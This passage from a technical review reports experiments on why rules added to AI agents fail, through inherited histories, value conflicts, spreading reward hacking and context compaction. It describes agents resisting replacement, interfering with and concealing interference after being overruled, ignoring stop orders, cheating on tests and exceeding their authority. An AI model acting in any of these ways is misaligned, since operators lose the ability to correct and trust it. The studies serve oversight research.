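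In the goal-switching task, models that struggled to pursue their goal put each new quarterly budget into the right stocks but kept the old ones. In one run, Qwen3-235B described two of its holdings as prime candidates for sale, then wrote that it had "no explicit sell orders" and kept them.

This is some of the closest evidence on what happens when an operator patches an agent after a long run of bad behaviour, and it is discouraging. A model that would have obeyed the rule from a clean start may not obey it when its context is full of violations. Replacing the model with a better one midway doesn't reliably help if the new model receives the old history. But in the experiment, the rule had been in the prompt all along and the history showed an agent ignoring it, whereas a patched agent's violations mostly came before the patch. Nobody told the new model that the earlier conduct was wrong,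 as an operator normally would. All the inherited histories also came from the same GPT-4o mini run, so the result may depend on details of that run.

Whether a model recovers from an inherited history depends on the task. Menon and colleagues repeated the tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients first while staff messages and deaths in the queue gave it reasons to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered, and only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Mistakes also last less long in a queue, because patients leave it to see a doctor, while a bad stock stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it.

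### When the operator rewrites the system prompt

In one of their experiments, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers edited the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, and the same model continued for ten more steps. The model faced pressure against its current goal in both phases. The models almost always followed one goal or the other completely. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched.

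The model had no sign that its prompt had been edited. It saw an instruction to keep emissions low and a history of 15 quarters in which it had done the opposite. In one run, the reasoning version of Claude concluded that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate", although it had followed its instructions at every step. Other models may have taken the same mismatch as a sign that the instruction was not meant literally. An operator who edits a running agent's system prompt could also send a message saying that the rule is new and replaces the old one. This would remove the contradiction, but the experiment did not test it.

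The researchers separately tested how well a model ranks instructions, which would be convenient for operators if it predicted the behavior above. They put the profit goal in the system prompt and then had the user ask for low emissions, with no other pressure. The table compares the results.

| Model | Continuing a drifting history | After the system prompt changed | System prompt against user |
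|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Returned to the goal | Switched | Followed the system prompt in every run |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Did not switch | Next best after the GPT models |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Identified the goal, pursued it imperfectly | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
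| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Drifted less than Qwen3-235B | Did not switch | Mostly followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Identified the goal, pursued it imperfectly | Usually switched | Better than the standard version |

Qwen3-235B was good at ranking instructions and poor at everything else, while Gemini reliably adopted a new system prompt despite being poor at ranking. A likely reason is that ranking applies only when two instructions conflict. The drifting history contained emails, news and the agent's own actions, but no instruction to drop the goal. Past actions have no rank, so a model can put the system prompt above every other instruction and still continue the pattern in its earlier turns. Seven newer models are too few to rule out a modest correlation, and the GPT models did well on all the tests. Still, a high score on a benchmark of conflicting instructions is weak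 evidence that a patch will work on an agent whose history already shows drift.

### Rules that oppose trained values

The competing goal can also come from the model's training. Developers train models to protect security and privacy, and an operator's rule may require less of either. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each agent worked through 12 programming tasks under a rule in an AGENTS.md file, which the harness placed in the system prompt.

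One rule put efficiency above security: it required the agent to trust an earlier login check instead of repeating it before each payment operation. The reversed rule required the agent to repeat the check. Two other pairs of rules set convenience against security (whether to write test passwords into the code) and the usefulness of data against privacy (whether to remove personal details from records). In half the conditions, the code contained comments against following the rule, ranging from a colleague's casual tip to a notice about legal compliance. A program checked the code after each task, and each condition had ten runs.

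When comments argued for security over the efficiency rule, GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often, reaching 100% by the ninth task. A judge model that counted only deliberate violations also found a rise from 0% to 100%. With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the 100% rate extends down to about 69%, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the upward trend is clear. Haiku and Grok rarely broke the efficiency rule. On the privacy pair, GPT-5 mini and Haiku drifted heavily from the rule requiring raw personal data once comments objected to it. GPT-5 mini went from no violations without comments to almost constant violations with them. Both models mostly obeyed the reversed rules, which protected security or privacy, even when comments argued for speed or convenience, but comments persuaded Grok to break the rule protecting privacy.

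Saebo and colleagues explain the asymmetry by a hierarchy of values in the models. GPT-5 mini's trained preference was not enough on its own to make it break the rule about personal data. It broke the rule only after the comments gave it a reason that it already tended to accept. Anthropic's constitution also lets Claude accept unverified requests for caution more readily, and a comment that claims to come from the legal department and asks the agent to remove personal details is such a request. Some of Haiku's violations might therefore be close to what its developer intended, even though they broke the rule in the operator's file.

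The comments for and against each value were also different texts, so one set may have been more persuasive. The rise over the session has two possible causes that the study does not separate. By the ninth task the agent had read many comments, and after its first violations its history also contained code that broke the rule.

Most patches that operators write after an incident ask for more caution, as the email rule does, and these results suggest that the model's training supports such patches. But operators also patch agents that are too cautious. Suppose the meeting agent keeps deleting mobile numbers from the staff reports, and the operator tells it to leave them in. The agent may comply for weeks, then start deleting them again after a colleague replies to a report with a complaint about privacy. Including a reason in the patch, such as "Staff have agreed to share these numbers internally",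 might help, but in the coding experiment GPT-5 mini broke the rule on personal data even though the rule came with a stated legal authorisation. If the agent must always follow the rule, the operator may need to retrain the model or enforce the rule in code.

### Prohibitions that agree with trained values

An agent can break a prohibition that its training supports if doing so seems to be the only way to reach a goal. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models that handled email for fictional companies. The researchers designed the scenarios so that a seriously harmful act seemed to be the agent's only way to protect its assigned goal or to avoid replacement by another model. With both motives present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash committed the act in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, GPT-4o in 15%, and Qwen3-235B in 9%. No model committed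 the act when neither motive was present.

These rates correspond to f, the violation rate without a rule. Anthropic reports that the models "often disobeyed" when told directly not to act this way. They generally chose an ethical route to their goal when the scenario offered one, which suggests writing such an alternative into the patch. For example, "If you cannot arrange a meeting without emailing an outsider, tell the organiser" gives the meeting agent a way to finish the job that a ban alone does not. The scenarios were extreme by design, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

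Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original tests. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found newer models overriding their operators in other simulated settings. In one, an agent at an AI laboratory had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project lead had overruled the agent, told it the decision was final and restricted where it could post. Twelve models each faced this situation 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and concealed its interference in 11. Nine other models interfered openly in between 5 and 13 runs, and one of the nine also interfered covertly in one run.

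Many of these agents didn't accept being overruled by a project lead, which is much like receiving a patch by message. In a different scenario, one GPT-5.5 run continued to act after the user had told it to stop, in order to warn investors after finding evidence that the user was deceiving them. This shows that a model may not obey an instruction to stop if it judges the instruction to be wrong.

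Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for situations that produce such failures, and they adjusted this one while testing it on a few models, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the failure would happen in ordinary work. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The open interventions are at least easier for an operator to handle, because the agent reports that it has not complied.

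### When breaking the rule has already paid off

Anthropic's scenarios were rare dilemmas, but coding agents face a milder version whenever a task rewards a shortcut. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Every agent's instructions told it to stop and explain if it could not complete the task, and forbade it to write code just to satisfy the test, so an agent could pass only by breaking that rule.

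Vaid used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, in most of the 17 experiments. When working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code that showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then varied how the record described the cheat. This is relevant to patches because an operator who catches a violation usually marks it as wrong and leaves it in the history. In one experiment, adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible reduced cheating only from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the cheats still showed the next agents how to pass the test, and 34% of those agents cheated.

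Agents repeated the accepted cheat nearly as often when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84 agents) as when it presented it as a teammate's (84 of 84). A single agent with a successful violation in its own history is in a similar position.

Explicit warnings did better, provided they came before the record had accepted the cheat. In these tests, an honest teammate posted a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if the record had already accepted it. In a separate test without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. These warnings came from other agents, and an operator's message ranks higher, so a real patch might work better than these figures suggest. Timing would probably still matter, because the meeting agent's outside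 emails may already have earned replies and confirmed meetings, which are its equivalent of an accepted label.

The effect also carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, although that problem's record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first problem also had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. As in the trading task, removing the history removed most of the effect. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would be enough, but recommends doing so.

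Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently. It saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. This result covers only one Anthropic model on one kind of task. Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

In all these experiments, someone had stated the rule or the goal. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed limits that the task implies but doesn't state. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. In one kind of case, a user asks which emails could be deleted and the agent deletes some. No task included a warning against exceeding the limit, and the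 agent could always finish without doing so.

Four current models ran every task in three harnesses at two levels of reasoning effort, which gave 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, for GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). Because nobody had stated the limit, these figures are closer to the rate at which an agent with a patch about journalists would go wrong in a situation the patch does not mention. They do not measure compliance with a patch.

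Agents overstepped more often under mundane pressure (23.5% of tasks) than under attack (17.6%). The researchers compared pairs of tasks in which the pressure was either a malicious instruction planted in the agent's materials or something mundane, such as an outdated instruction in its memory or an approved procedure with extra steps. Patched agents face mundane pressure every day, for example when an old note that says "Always confirm by email" stays in memory after the operator bans outside email.

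Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This does not prove that asking prevents overstepping, since agents may ask more often when the limit is easier to see. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and consulted the user, the first question came after the first unauthorised act. The instruction "Ask if you are unsure" would probably not have prevented those acts, while "Ask before you send anything to a new address" at least specifies when to ask.

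The runs were limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so they can't show whether overstepping increases over a long session. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and harness. In 24.3% of the 720 pairings of agent and task, at least one of the three runs went out of bounds. If each run had an independent 19% chance of a violation, the figure would be about 47%, so an agent that fails a task once tends to fail it again. An operator who has seen one violation can therefore estimate f and c for that case by rerunning the task several times without the patch and several times with it.

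## Experiments on context compaction

In nearly all the experiments so far, the rule stayed in the context, so a patch could fail only if the agent didn't follow it. Compaction can remove the rule, so the violation rate after compaction depends mainly on how often the rule is retained (r) and on the violation rate without it (f).

### What compaction replaces

A harness starts compaction when the history reaches a set length. Anthropic's API guide *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 tokens. Salle and colleagues say compaction usually starts at 90% to 95% of the context window, but *Slipstream* (2026) reports that systems compact well before the window is full, because models become less accurate as their input grows. The agent pauses while a model, usually the one doing the task, writes the summary.

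Summaries are short even when the history is long. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries of 100,000-token histories were about 350 to 860 tokens long, and that summaries of histories a tenth as long were a similar size. A summary therefore has only a few hundred tokens to cover both a rule and everything else that happened in the session.

The prompt for the summary varies between systems. Anthropic's default asks for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and doesn't mention rules. The prompt of Pi, a harness component that the OpenClaw agent uses, has a section for constraints and preferences. OpenCode, the harness in Salle and colleagues' experiments, also asks for constraints that should persist. Developers can write their own prompt for Anthropic's models, but it replaces the default completely, so they have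 to request the ordinary progress notes as well as the rules.

Harnesses also differ in what they keep word for word. By default, Anthropic's service drops every message before the summary, although the developer's software can pause at that point and restore instructions. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a newer version in which the software decides when to compact and can leave the last few turns intact. According to Anthropic, Claude Code rereads the main project file and up to five recently modified files after a compaction. *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents to work through compactions, keeps the original task prompt and the latest step and replaces everything in between.

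A design like RECAP's preserves a rule given at the start but can lose one added later. Suppose the meeting agent's original task is to confirm each meeting by email with everyone attending, and two hours later the operator sends a message banning outside email. After compaction, the agent still has the original task in full, but it has the ban only if the summary restates it.

### Why a summary leaves the rule out

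A typical summary covers what the agent has done, what remains and what to do next. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Missing Boundary* that such a summary can be coherent without mentioning what the agent must not do. In one of their simulated tasks, an agent prepares to restore an earlier version of a faulty web service. The researchers gave it a summary that kept the goal and the version to restore but omitted the need for the release owner's approval, and the agent went ahead without asking. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task. This could exclude prohibitions, since the agent can continue without them, though not correctly.

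Following a ban also adds less to the history than carrying out a required action does, so a model summarising an hour of the meeting agent's work may see the email rule only once.

These explanations are hypotheses, but a poor prompt is clearly not the whole problem. OpenCode's summaries dropped rules even though the model was prompted to include them. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's default prompt instructing the model to preserve every lasting user requirement. In long chat sessions, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another, but the summaries still omitted most rules.

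### A ban on outside email, before and after

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested nine rules, one of them almost identical to the email rule in the earlier examples. Each episode began with a rule, continued with a long stretch of ordinary work, and ended with a request that would break the rule, such as emailing a contract draft to an outside lawyer. The agent had all the information it needed and had to answer with a single tool call, which a program then checked. In each condition, Chen ran every rule three times on each of seven models, for 27 episodes per model and 189 in total. The seven conditions together made 1,323 episodes. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation, and its last row pools the seven models.

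| Model | No rule given | Rule in full history | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 47 | 0 | 30 |

DeepSeek and Kimi did worse after compaction than with no rule. DeepSeek committed 16 violations after compaction and 10 with no rule, while Kimi committed 16 and 13. Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending request look like routine work while omitting the rule against it, but the samples are too small to establish this. It is safer to conclude that the rule no longer had a visible effect on these two models.

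For five of the models, a judge model found that the compacted text still contained the rule in 90 of 405 cases, and the agent never broke the rule in those cases. In the other 315, the agent broke it 38% of the time. Some of these sessions included deliberate tampering. Someone who can plant text in material the agent reads can make a summary more likely to omit a rule. In terms of the formula, r = 90/405 = 0.22, c = 1 and f = 0.38, which gives a violation rate of 0.78 × 0.38 = 0.30.

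Chen also edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was visible in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary. Ying and colleagues did the same with five models in simulated jobs such as refunds and database maintenance. Across ten kinds of work, agents broke the rules in 62% of runs when the rules were missing and in none when they were present. In four of the ten, the researchers also tested summaries directly, and agents broke the rules in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none when it kept them. Those four had the highest violation rates of the ten, so 62% is the more representative figure. In a separate set of tasks, agents broke the rules in 9% of runs even when the rules were fully visible.

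Ying and colleagues removed the rules on purpose, so their results estimate f but not how often real summaries omit a rule. Chen's 30% depends on how often the summaries omitted rules, and Chen chose a tight word limit. With a 300-word limit, 88% of rules survived and the violation rate was 7%. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and the rate was 28%. Chen also tested the memory components of several widely used agent frameworks. The violation rate of a LangGraph agent running DeepSeek rose from 0% to 65%. With the official summariser of LangMem, a related library, the rate reached 95% for DeepSeek and 70% for GLM-5.1. These tests had only 20 runs each, and most used DeepSeek, one of the two models that did worst in the main experiment.

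### System prompt or message

Chen then tested three models with the five organisation-specific rules put in different places. Compaction added no violations when the rule was in the system message, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, by 45 when it was a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool's output.

The system message did better because the harness exempted it from compaction, not because it ranks higher among instructions. An operator can therefore get the full benefit by moving the sentence from the chat to the system prompt, if the harness preserves that prompt, as most do.

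*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reached the same conclusion by replaying recorded histories from two agent frameworks under increasingly tight limits. Rules in protected system or agent state survived at every limit. The same rules stored as ordinary history disappeared, were weakened, or survived only because the harness exceeded its limit. Weakening is easy to overlook because the summary still mentions the subject. For example, "Do not email anyone outside the company" might become "The user prefers internal recipients", which permits the external emails that the original rule prohibited.

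### Who writes the summary

Chen tried every pairing of three models, since one model can write the summary and another can continue from it. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 15 episodes that had a violation.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek continues | GLM continues | Claude continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM rarely broke the rule in the main experiment, but it did so about half the time when it continued from DeepSeek's summaries. It had done well earlier because its own summaries kept the rule. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent. The top row doesn't fully fit that conclusion, because violation rates among agents that received DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93%. The summariser mostly determines r, and the agent determines f. An operator who has a cheaper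 model write the summaries may therefore shorten the life of every patch in the conversation, even without changing the agent.

### Company rules and trained norms

Compaction reduced compliance much less for norms that models learn in training than for other rules. Compliance fell by 62 points for the ban on outside email, by 67 for a rule to write only in English, and by 33 to 43 for rules on spending, where to send status reports and which server region to use. The average drop across these five rules was 50 points. Across four norms that models learn in training, the average drop was 6 points. Compliance fell by 14 points for a ban on deleting a production database and by 10 for a ban on reading a private login key, and it did not change for bans on disclosing a customer's social security number and disabling audit logs.

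This gap could arise even if the summaries kept the safety norms no better than the others. A model trained to protect social security numbers refuses to disclose one even if nothing in the context forbids it, so f is close to zero. But a model doesn't learn from training that one particular company wants its email kept internal.

Most patches belong with the company rules, because an operator writes a patch when the agent does something its training did not prevent. So f was high before the patch and will probably be high again if the patch disappears. Standard safety tests are a poor way to detect a lost patch, because an agent that has forgotten the email rule would still refuse to hand over a customer's social security number.

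### An inbox with a rule to wait

Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest which to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to." They modelled the test on an incident that Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, had reported in February 2026. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and the instruction was the only safeguard against deletion. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and a script sent messages such as "Keep going," which told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion.

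The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. In one of these, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional mail and spam, and the agent removed ten messages. The 100 sessions came from 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent sessions would.

The summary kept the rule in 25 sessions, and the agent still deleted emails in 2 of them (8%). The rule was missing from the summary in the other 75, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). The formula gives 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.75 × 0.37 = 0.02 + 0.28 = 0.30. The value of f, 37%, is almost the same as Chen's 38%, although the models and tasks were different.

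### How much of a rule's effect survives

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 rules in long histories of three kinds: chats, sessions with tools and online research. The compacted text retained 17% of the rules in an unweighted average over eight compaction methods and the three kinds of history, with results ranging from 0% to 98%. Two methods that do not summarise, one keeping only the last five turns and one deleting individual words, retained almost none of the rules. GPT-5.4-mini with the Pi prompt retained 98% of rules in research sessions but 7% in chats. The chats were especially hard because each one joined about 128 separate conversations, so the rule in the first message had to seem relevant after many changes of subject.

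A rule can also lose its effect without vanishing, so the researchers measured obedience too. After each context, they asked a question with two possible answers, only one of which obeyed the rule. An agent with no rule would pick the obedient answer about half the time, and they correct for this with a measure called effective retention:

effective retention = (c₁ − c₀) / (c₂ − c₀)

Here c₁ is the share of obedient answers after compaction, c₀ is the share with a full history that never contained the rule, and c₂ is the share when the researchers add the rule after the summary, just before the question. An effective retention of 1 means that compaction did not weaken the rule's effect, and 0 means that the rule had no effect after compaction. In the tool sessions, gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's default prompt had c₁ = 58.5%, c₀ = 46.1% and c₂ = 98.3%. Effective retention was therefore 12.4/52.2,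 or 23.8%, which is much lower than the raw figure of 58.5% suggests.

Compaction caused only part of that loss. With the full history and the rule still at the top, obedience was 65.1%, or 36% on the same scale. A small Qwen model obeyed more often after compaction (59.8%) than with the full history (45.7%), perhaps because a rule that survives compaction is easier to follow in a shorter context.

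The damage was much clearer when gpt-oss-120b wrote its own answers and could call tools, as a real agent does. Obedience to the six rules that suited this format fell from 73.4% with the full history to 31.8% after compaction, close to the 27.8% measured without any rule. Obedience was 99.7% when the rule came after the summary.

### Position, repetition and wording

The researchers also varied where the rule appeared in the history. With the Pi prompt in tool sessions, gpt-oss-120b retained 36% of rules placed in the first user message, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the last message before compaction. Halving the length of the history raised retention from the first message to 59% and left retention from the last message almost unchanged. They attribute this to the model making better use of text close to the instruction to summarise, which comes at the end.

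This fits the earlier suggestion that a patch is safest at its first compaction, while it is still recent. However, Wang and colleagues did not test what happens to a late rule at a second compaction.

A rule's position matters even more when the harness cuts text without summarising it. In Chen's comparison, keeping only recent messages led to violations in 38% of episodes, and ordinary summaries led to violations in 26%. Keeping both the oldest and the newest messages led to no violations, but only because the rule was in the oldest message. A patch sent midway through an episode would be cut once it was no longer among the newest messages.

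Repeating the rule at different points in the history raised retention, mostly over the first ten repetitions, with almost no gain after about thirty. Starting a rule with "This is an important constraint:" also raised retention, from 24% to 38% with the Pi prompt and from 9% to 22% with Anthropic's. "For the rest of this session" raised it slightly less, and using both phrases was little better than using one. These phrases are easy to add, so an operator might as well use them, but most rules were still lost even with them.

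### After many compactions

A long job may go through dozens of compactions, and each summary is based partly on the previous one. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, displays a warning that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate. In Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

Salle and colleagues tracked whether context summaries kept three rules against cheating while agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch. The first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Once a rule was gone, nothing in the context could restore it. Part of the rise may come from a change in the mix of models, because the models that compacted most often also dropped the most rules. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary and GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76,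 while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 and never lost all three at once.

The same researchers examined 44 recorded sessions in which people worked with coding agents. The next summary preserved 81% of users' 269 stated requirements, far above Wang and colleagues' 17%. Users of coding agents mostly specify what to build, and summaries omitted only 6% of requests for features. They omitted 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent could touch, about six times the rate for features. The agent can also recover a feature from its files if it is already in the code, while a limit on the agent's conduct, such as the email rule, often exists only in the conversation.

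If each compaction independently kept such a limit 63% of the time, about 10% of these limits would remain after five compactions. The real decline is probably slower, because a rule stated clearly in one summary is easy to copy into the next.

### Does a lost rule get broken?

An omitted rule does no harm until the agent has a reason and an opportunity to break it. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, agents without the rules never broke them when the forbidden action was unavailable. Deadlines and other pressure had a much smaller effect than the availability of the action, raising the overall violation rate from 14.5% to 17.7%.

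In ordinary work, Salle and colleagues found little difference in violations between rules that the latest summary had omitted and rules it had kept. In the programming tasks, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the summary had omitted it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. In the recorded sessions, counting only requirements that became relevant again, the figures were 29% (7 of 24) and 19% (26 of 137). Chance could explain both gaps, and half of the omitted requirements never came up again. When Claude Opus 4.6 cheated, it usually did so before its first compaction, so lost rules cannot explain most of its violations. Santos-Grueiro also saw no unsafe action in 90 behavioural tests and concludes that a missing rule does not by itself show that an agent will misbehave.

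These results are consistent with Chen's much higher rates because Chen asked for the forbidden act immediately after compaction, and in most sessions nobody asks for it. But the operator of the meeting agent wrote the email rule because the agent was contacting outsiders during its normal work, and the situations that led it to do so will keep arising. Chen's figures are probably the better guide for a patch like this, while Salle and colleagues' figures are better suited to a rule against something the agent had never done.

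### Pinning and rule extraction

Pinning avoids summarising the rule. The harness keeps the rule outside the text it compacts and reinserts it word for word after each compaction. Chen found no violations with pinning in any of the seven models, and it used only about 47 tokens. The agents completed 99% of permitted actions, such as sending email within the company, compared with 90% when the rule was simply in the history, so pinning did not make them overcautious. Adding 15 unrelated rules to the pinned text did no harm.

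Pinning was less effective when a later message, presented as coming from the operator, cancelled the rule. Violations then occurred in 17% of episodes. Labelling the pinned text as impossible to override reduced this to 10%. A model can't reliably tell a genuine update from an imitation when both are text in its context. To change a pinned rule, the operator should edit the pinned text itself.

Many operators can pin a rule without special software, because the system prompt and Claude Code's main project file already work as pins. A developer's software can also pin a rule by reinserting it during the pause that Anthropic's compaction service provides.

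Pinning requires someone to identify the rule first. Wang and colleagues automated that step with a small model that reads each user message as it arrives, copies any lasting rule into a list and adds the list to the context after each summary. This method retained 90% to 95% of the rules, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

The extractor may work less well for patches than for the rules in the experiment. It reads only users' messages, so it would miss a correction in a memory file. It is also instructed to ignore one-off corrections, and could easily mistake "Stop emailing that journalist" for one. "From now on, do not email anyone outside the company" is a safer wording. The design also adds rules without removing any, so a ban that the operator later lifts could stay on the list.

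*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, argues that rules are lost because harnesses rewrite the history, not because they shorten it, and suggests replacing old tool outputs with placeholders instead. In one experiment, this method solved as many coding problems as summarising did. But the experiment counted solved problems, not whether agents kept following rules, and Salle and colleagues note that it always kept the original task prompt, so the rules in that prompt could not disappear. Placeholders help only because they leave the messages people typed unchanged. Shortening the history without rewriting it can still lose a rule. When Chen tested a component of the AutoGen framework that just discards old messages, DeepSeek broke the rule in all 20 runs.

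### Why restating the rule still left 13%

In the inbox test, Wang and colleagues also tried adding the rule to the first message after compaction. The agent then deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. Pinning in Chen's experiment is a very similar fix, but it left no violations in 189 episodes, which suggests a true rate below about 2%.

One difference is the number of chances to fail. Chen's episodes ended with a single tool call. The inbox agent kept working through its mail, and one deletion made the whole session count as a violation. If it had 100 chances to delete something, a 0.14% risk each time would produce a violation in 13% of sessions.

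The rules also differed in when they stop applying. A ban on outside email applies until somebody changes it, but "don't act until I tell you to" ends when the user gives permission, so the agent has to judge whether that has happened. In one failure, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step, and eventually deleted eight messages. The repeated "Keep going" and summaries that described the job as deletion may have made this mistake more likely.

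The experiments also used different models, and neither study separates these causes. For rules that apply until the user gives permission, an operator could try specifying what counts as permission, for example "Delete nothing until a message from me contains the word APPROVED." A harness could check for that word before it runs the delete tool, so the model would not have to judge whether permission had been given.

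## Experiments on new sessions and stored corrections

An agent keeps a summary of its earlier work after compaction, but not when a new session starts. A correction the operator typed into an earlier conversation therefore carries over to a new session only if a person or program stored it elsewhere.

### Routes into a new session

A correction can reach a new session through the system prompt, a project file or a note the agent saved for itself. When there are many notes, a retrieval system may select which ones to insert, usually by how closely they match the current task.

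Notes are less dependable than a system prompt, because a model or program has to save the correction and later load it at the right time. Retention in the new session is then a product:

r = share of corrections saved × share of relevant occasions on which a saved correction loads

If the agent saves 80% of corrections and the retrieval system finds the right one 70% of the time, r is only 0.56.

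Codex, for example, writes its notes in the background after a conversation has been idle for a while. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, it may postpone this when the user is close to a usage limit, and it skips short sessions, so an operator who opens a session just to type the email rule might leave no note. OpenAI advises users to keep rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md and to treat notes as an aid to recall. In Claude Code, the model selects which corrections to save, and Anthropic says the notes stay on the machine where the model wrote them. If the meeting agent runs on two servers, a correction saved on one doesn't reach the other.

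Codex combines the AGENTS.md files it finds, starting in the project's top folder and ending in the one where the agent is working. Later files override earlier ones. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* gives a default limit of 32 kilobytes for the total, and Codex stops adding files when it reaches that limit, so it omits the files that should have overridden the rest.

### Having a rule and following it

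A correction can reach the new session and still have little effect. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TellOnce*, using 32 long transcripts from about two months of one person's work with coding agents. They found 142 cases in which the user had corrected something the agent did, and turned 19 of these into new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent removed its temporary files before finishing. The task prompts did not mention the preference under test. The stored rules and memories came from the other 123 cases, so the agent could benefit only from corrections the user had made on other occasions.

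Six models attempted the tasks. The last column of the table, calculated from the column before it, shows how much each method reduced violations compared with giving no rules.

| What the agent received | Checks passed | Reduction in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 31.6% | – |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% | 16% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% | 34% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% | 33% |
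| Relevant rules with explicit conditions and checks | 70.1% | 56% |

Agents still failed 45% of the checks when every rule was in the context in plain text. Some acknowledged the rule or repeated it in their plan but then didn't follow it. Others treated it as less important than finishing the task. The number of rules was probably not the problem, since removing the irrelevant ones changed the failure rate by only one percentage point, or about two of the 174 judgements in each condition.

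Compliance here was far lower than in Chen's compaction experiment, where no agent broke a rule that was visible in the full history. Chen's agents had to refuse a single forbidden request, while many of these rules concerned habits or chores at the end of a job. Zhou and colleagues also kept only preferences that had caused trouble repeatedly, so they tested the rules this user's agents were most likely to break. Operators write patches for the same kind of recurring problems, which makes the experiment a good model for patches, but the percentages depend on one person's preferences.

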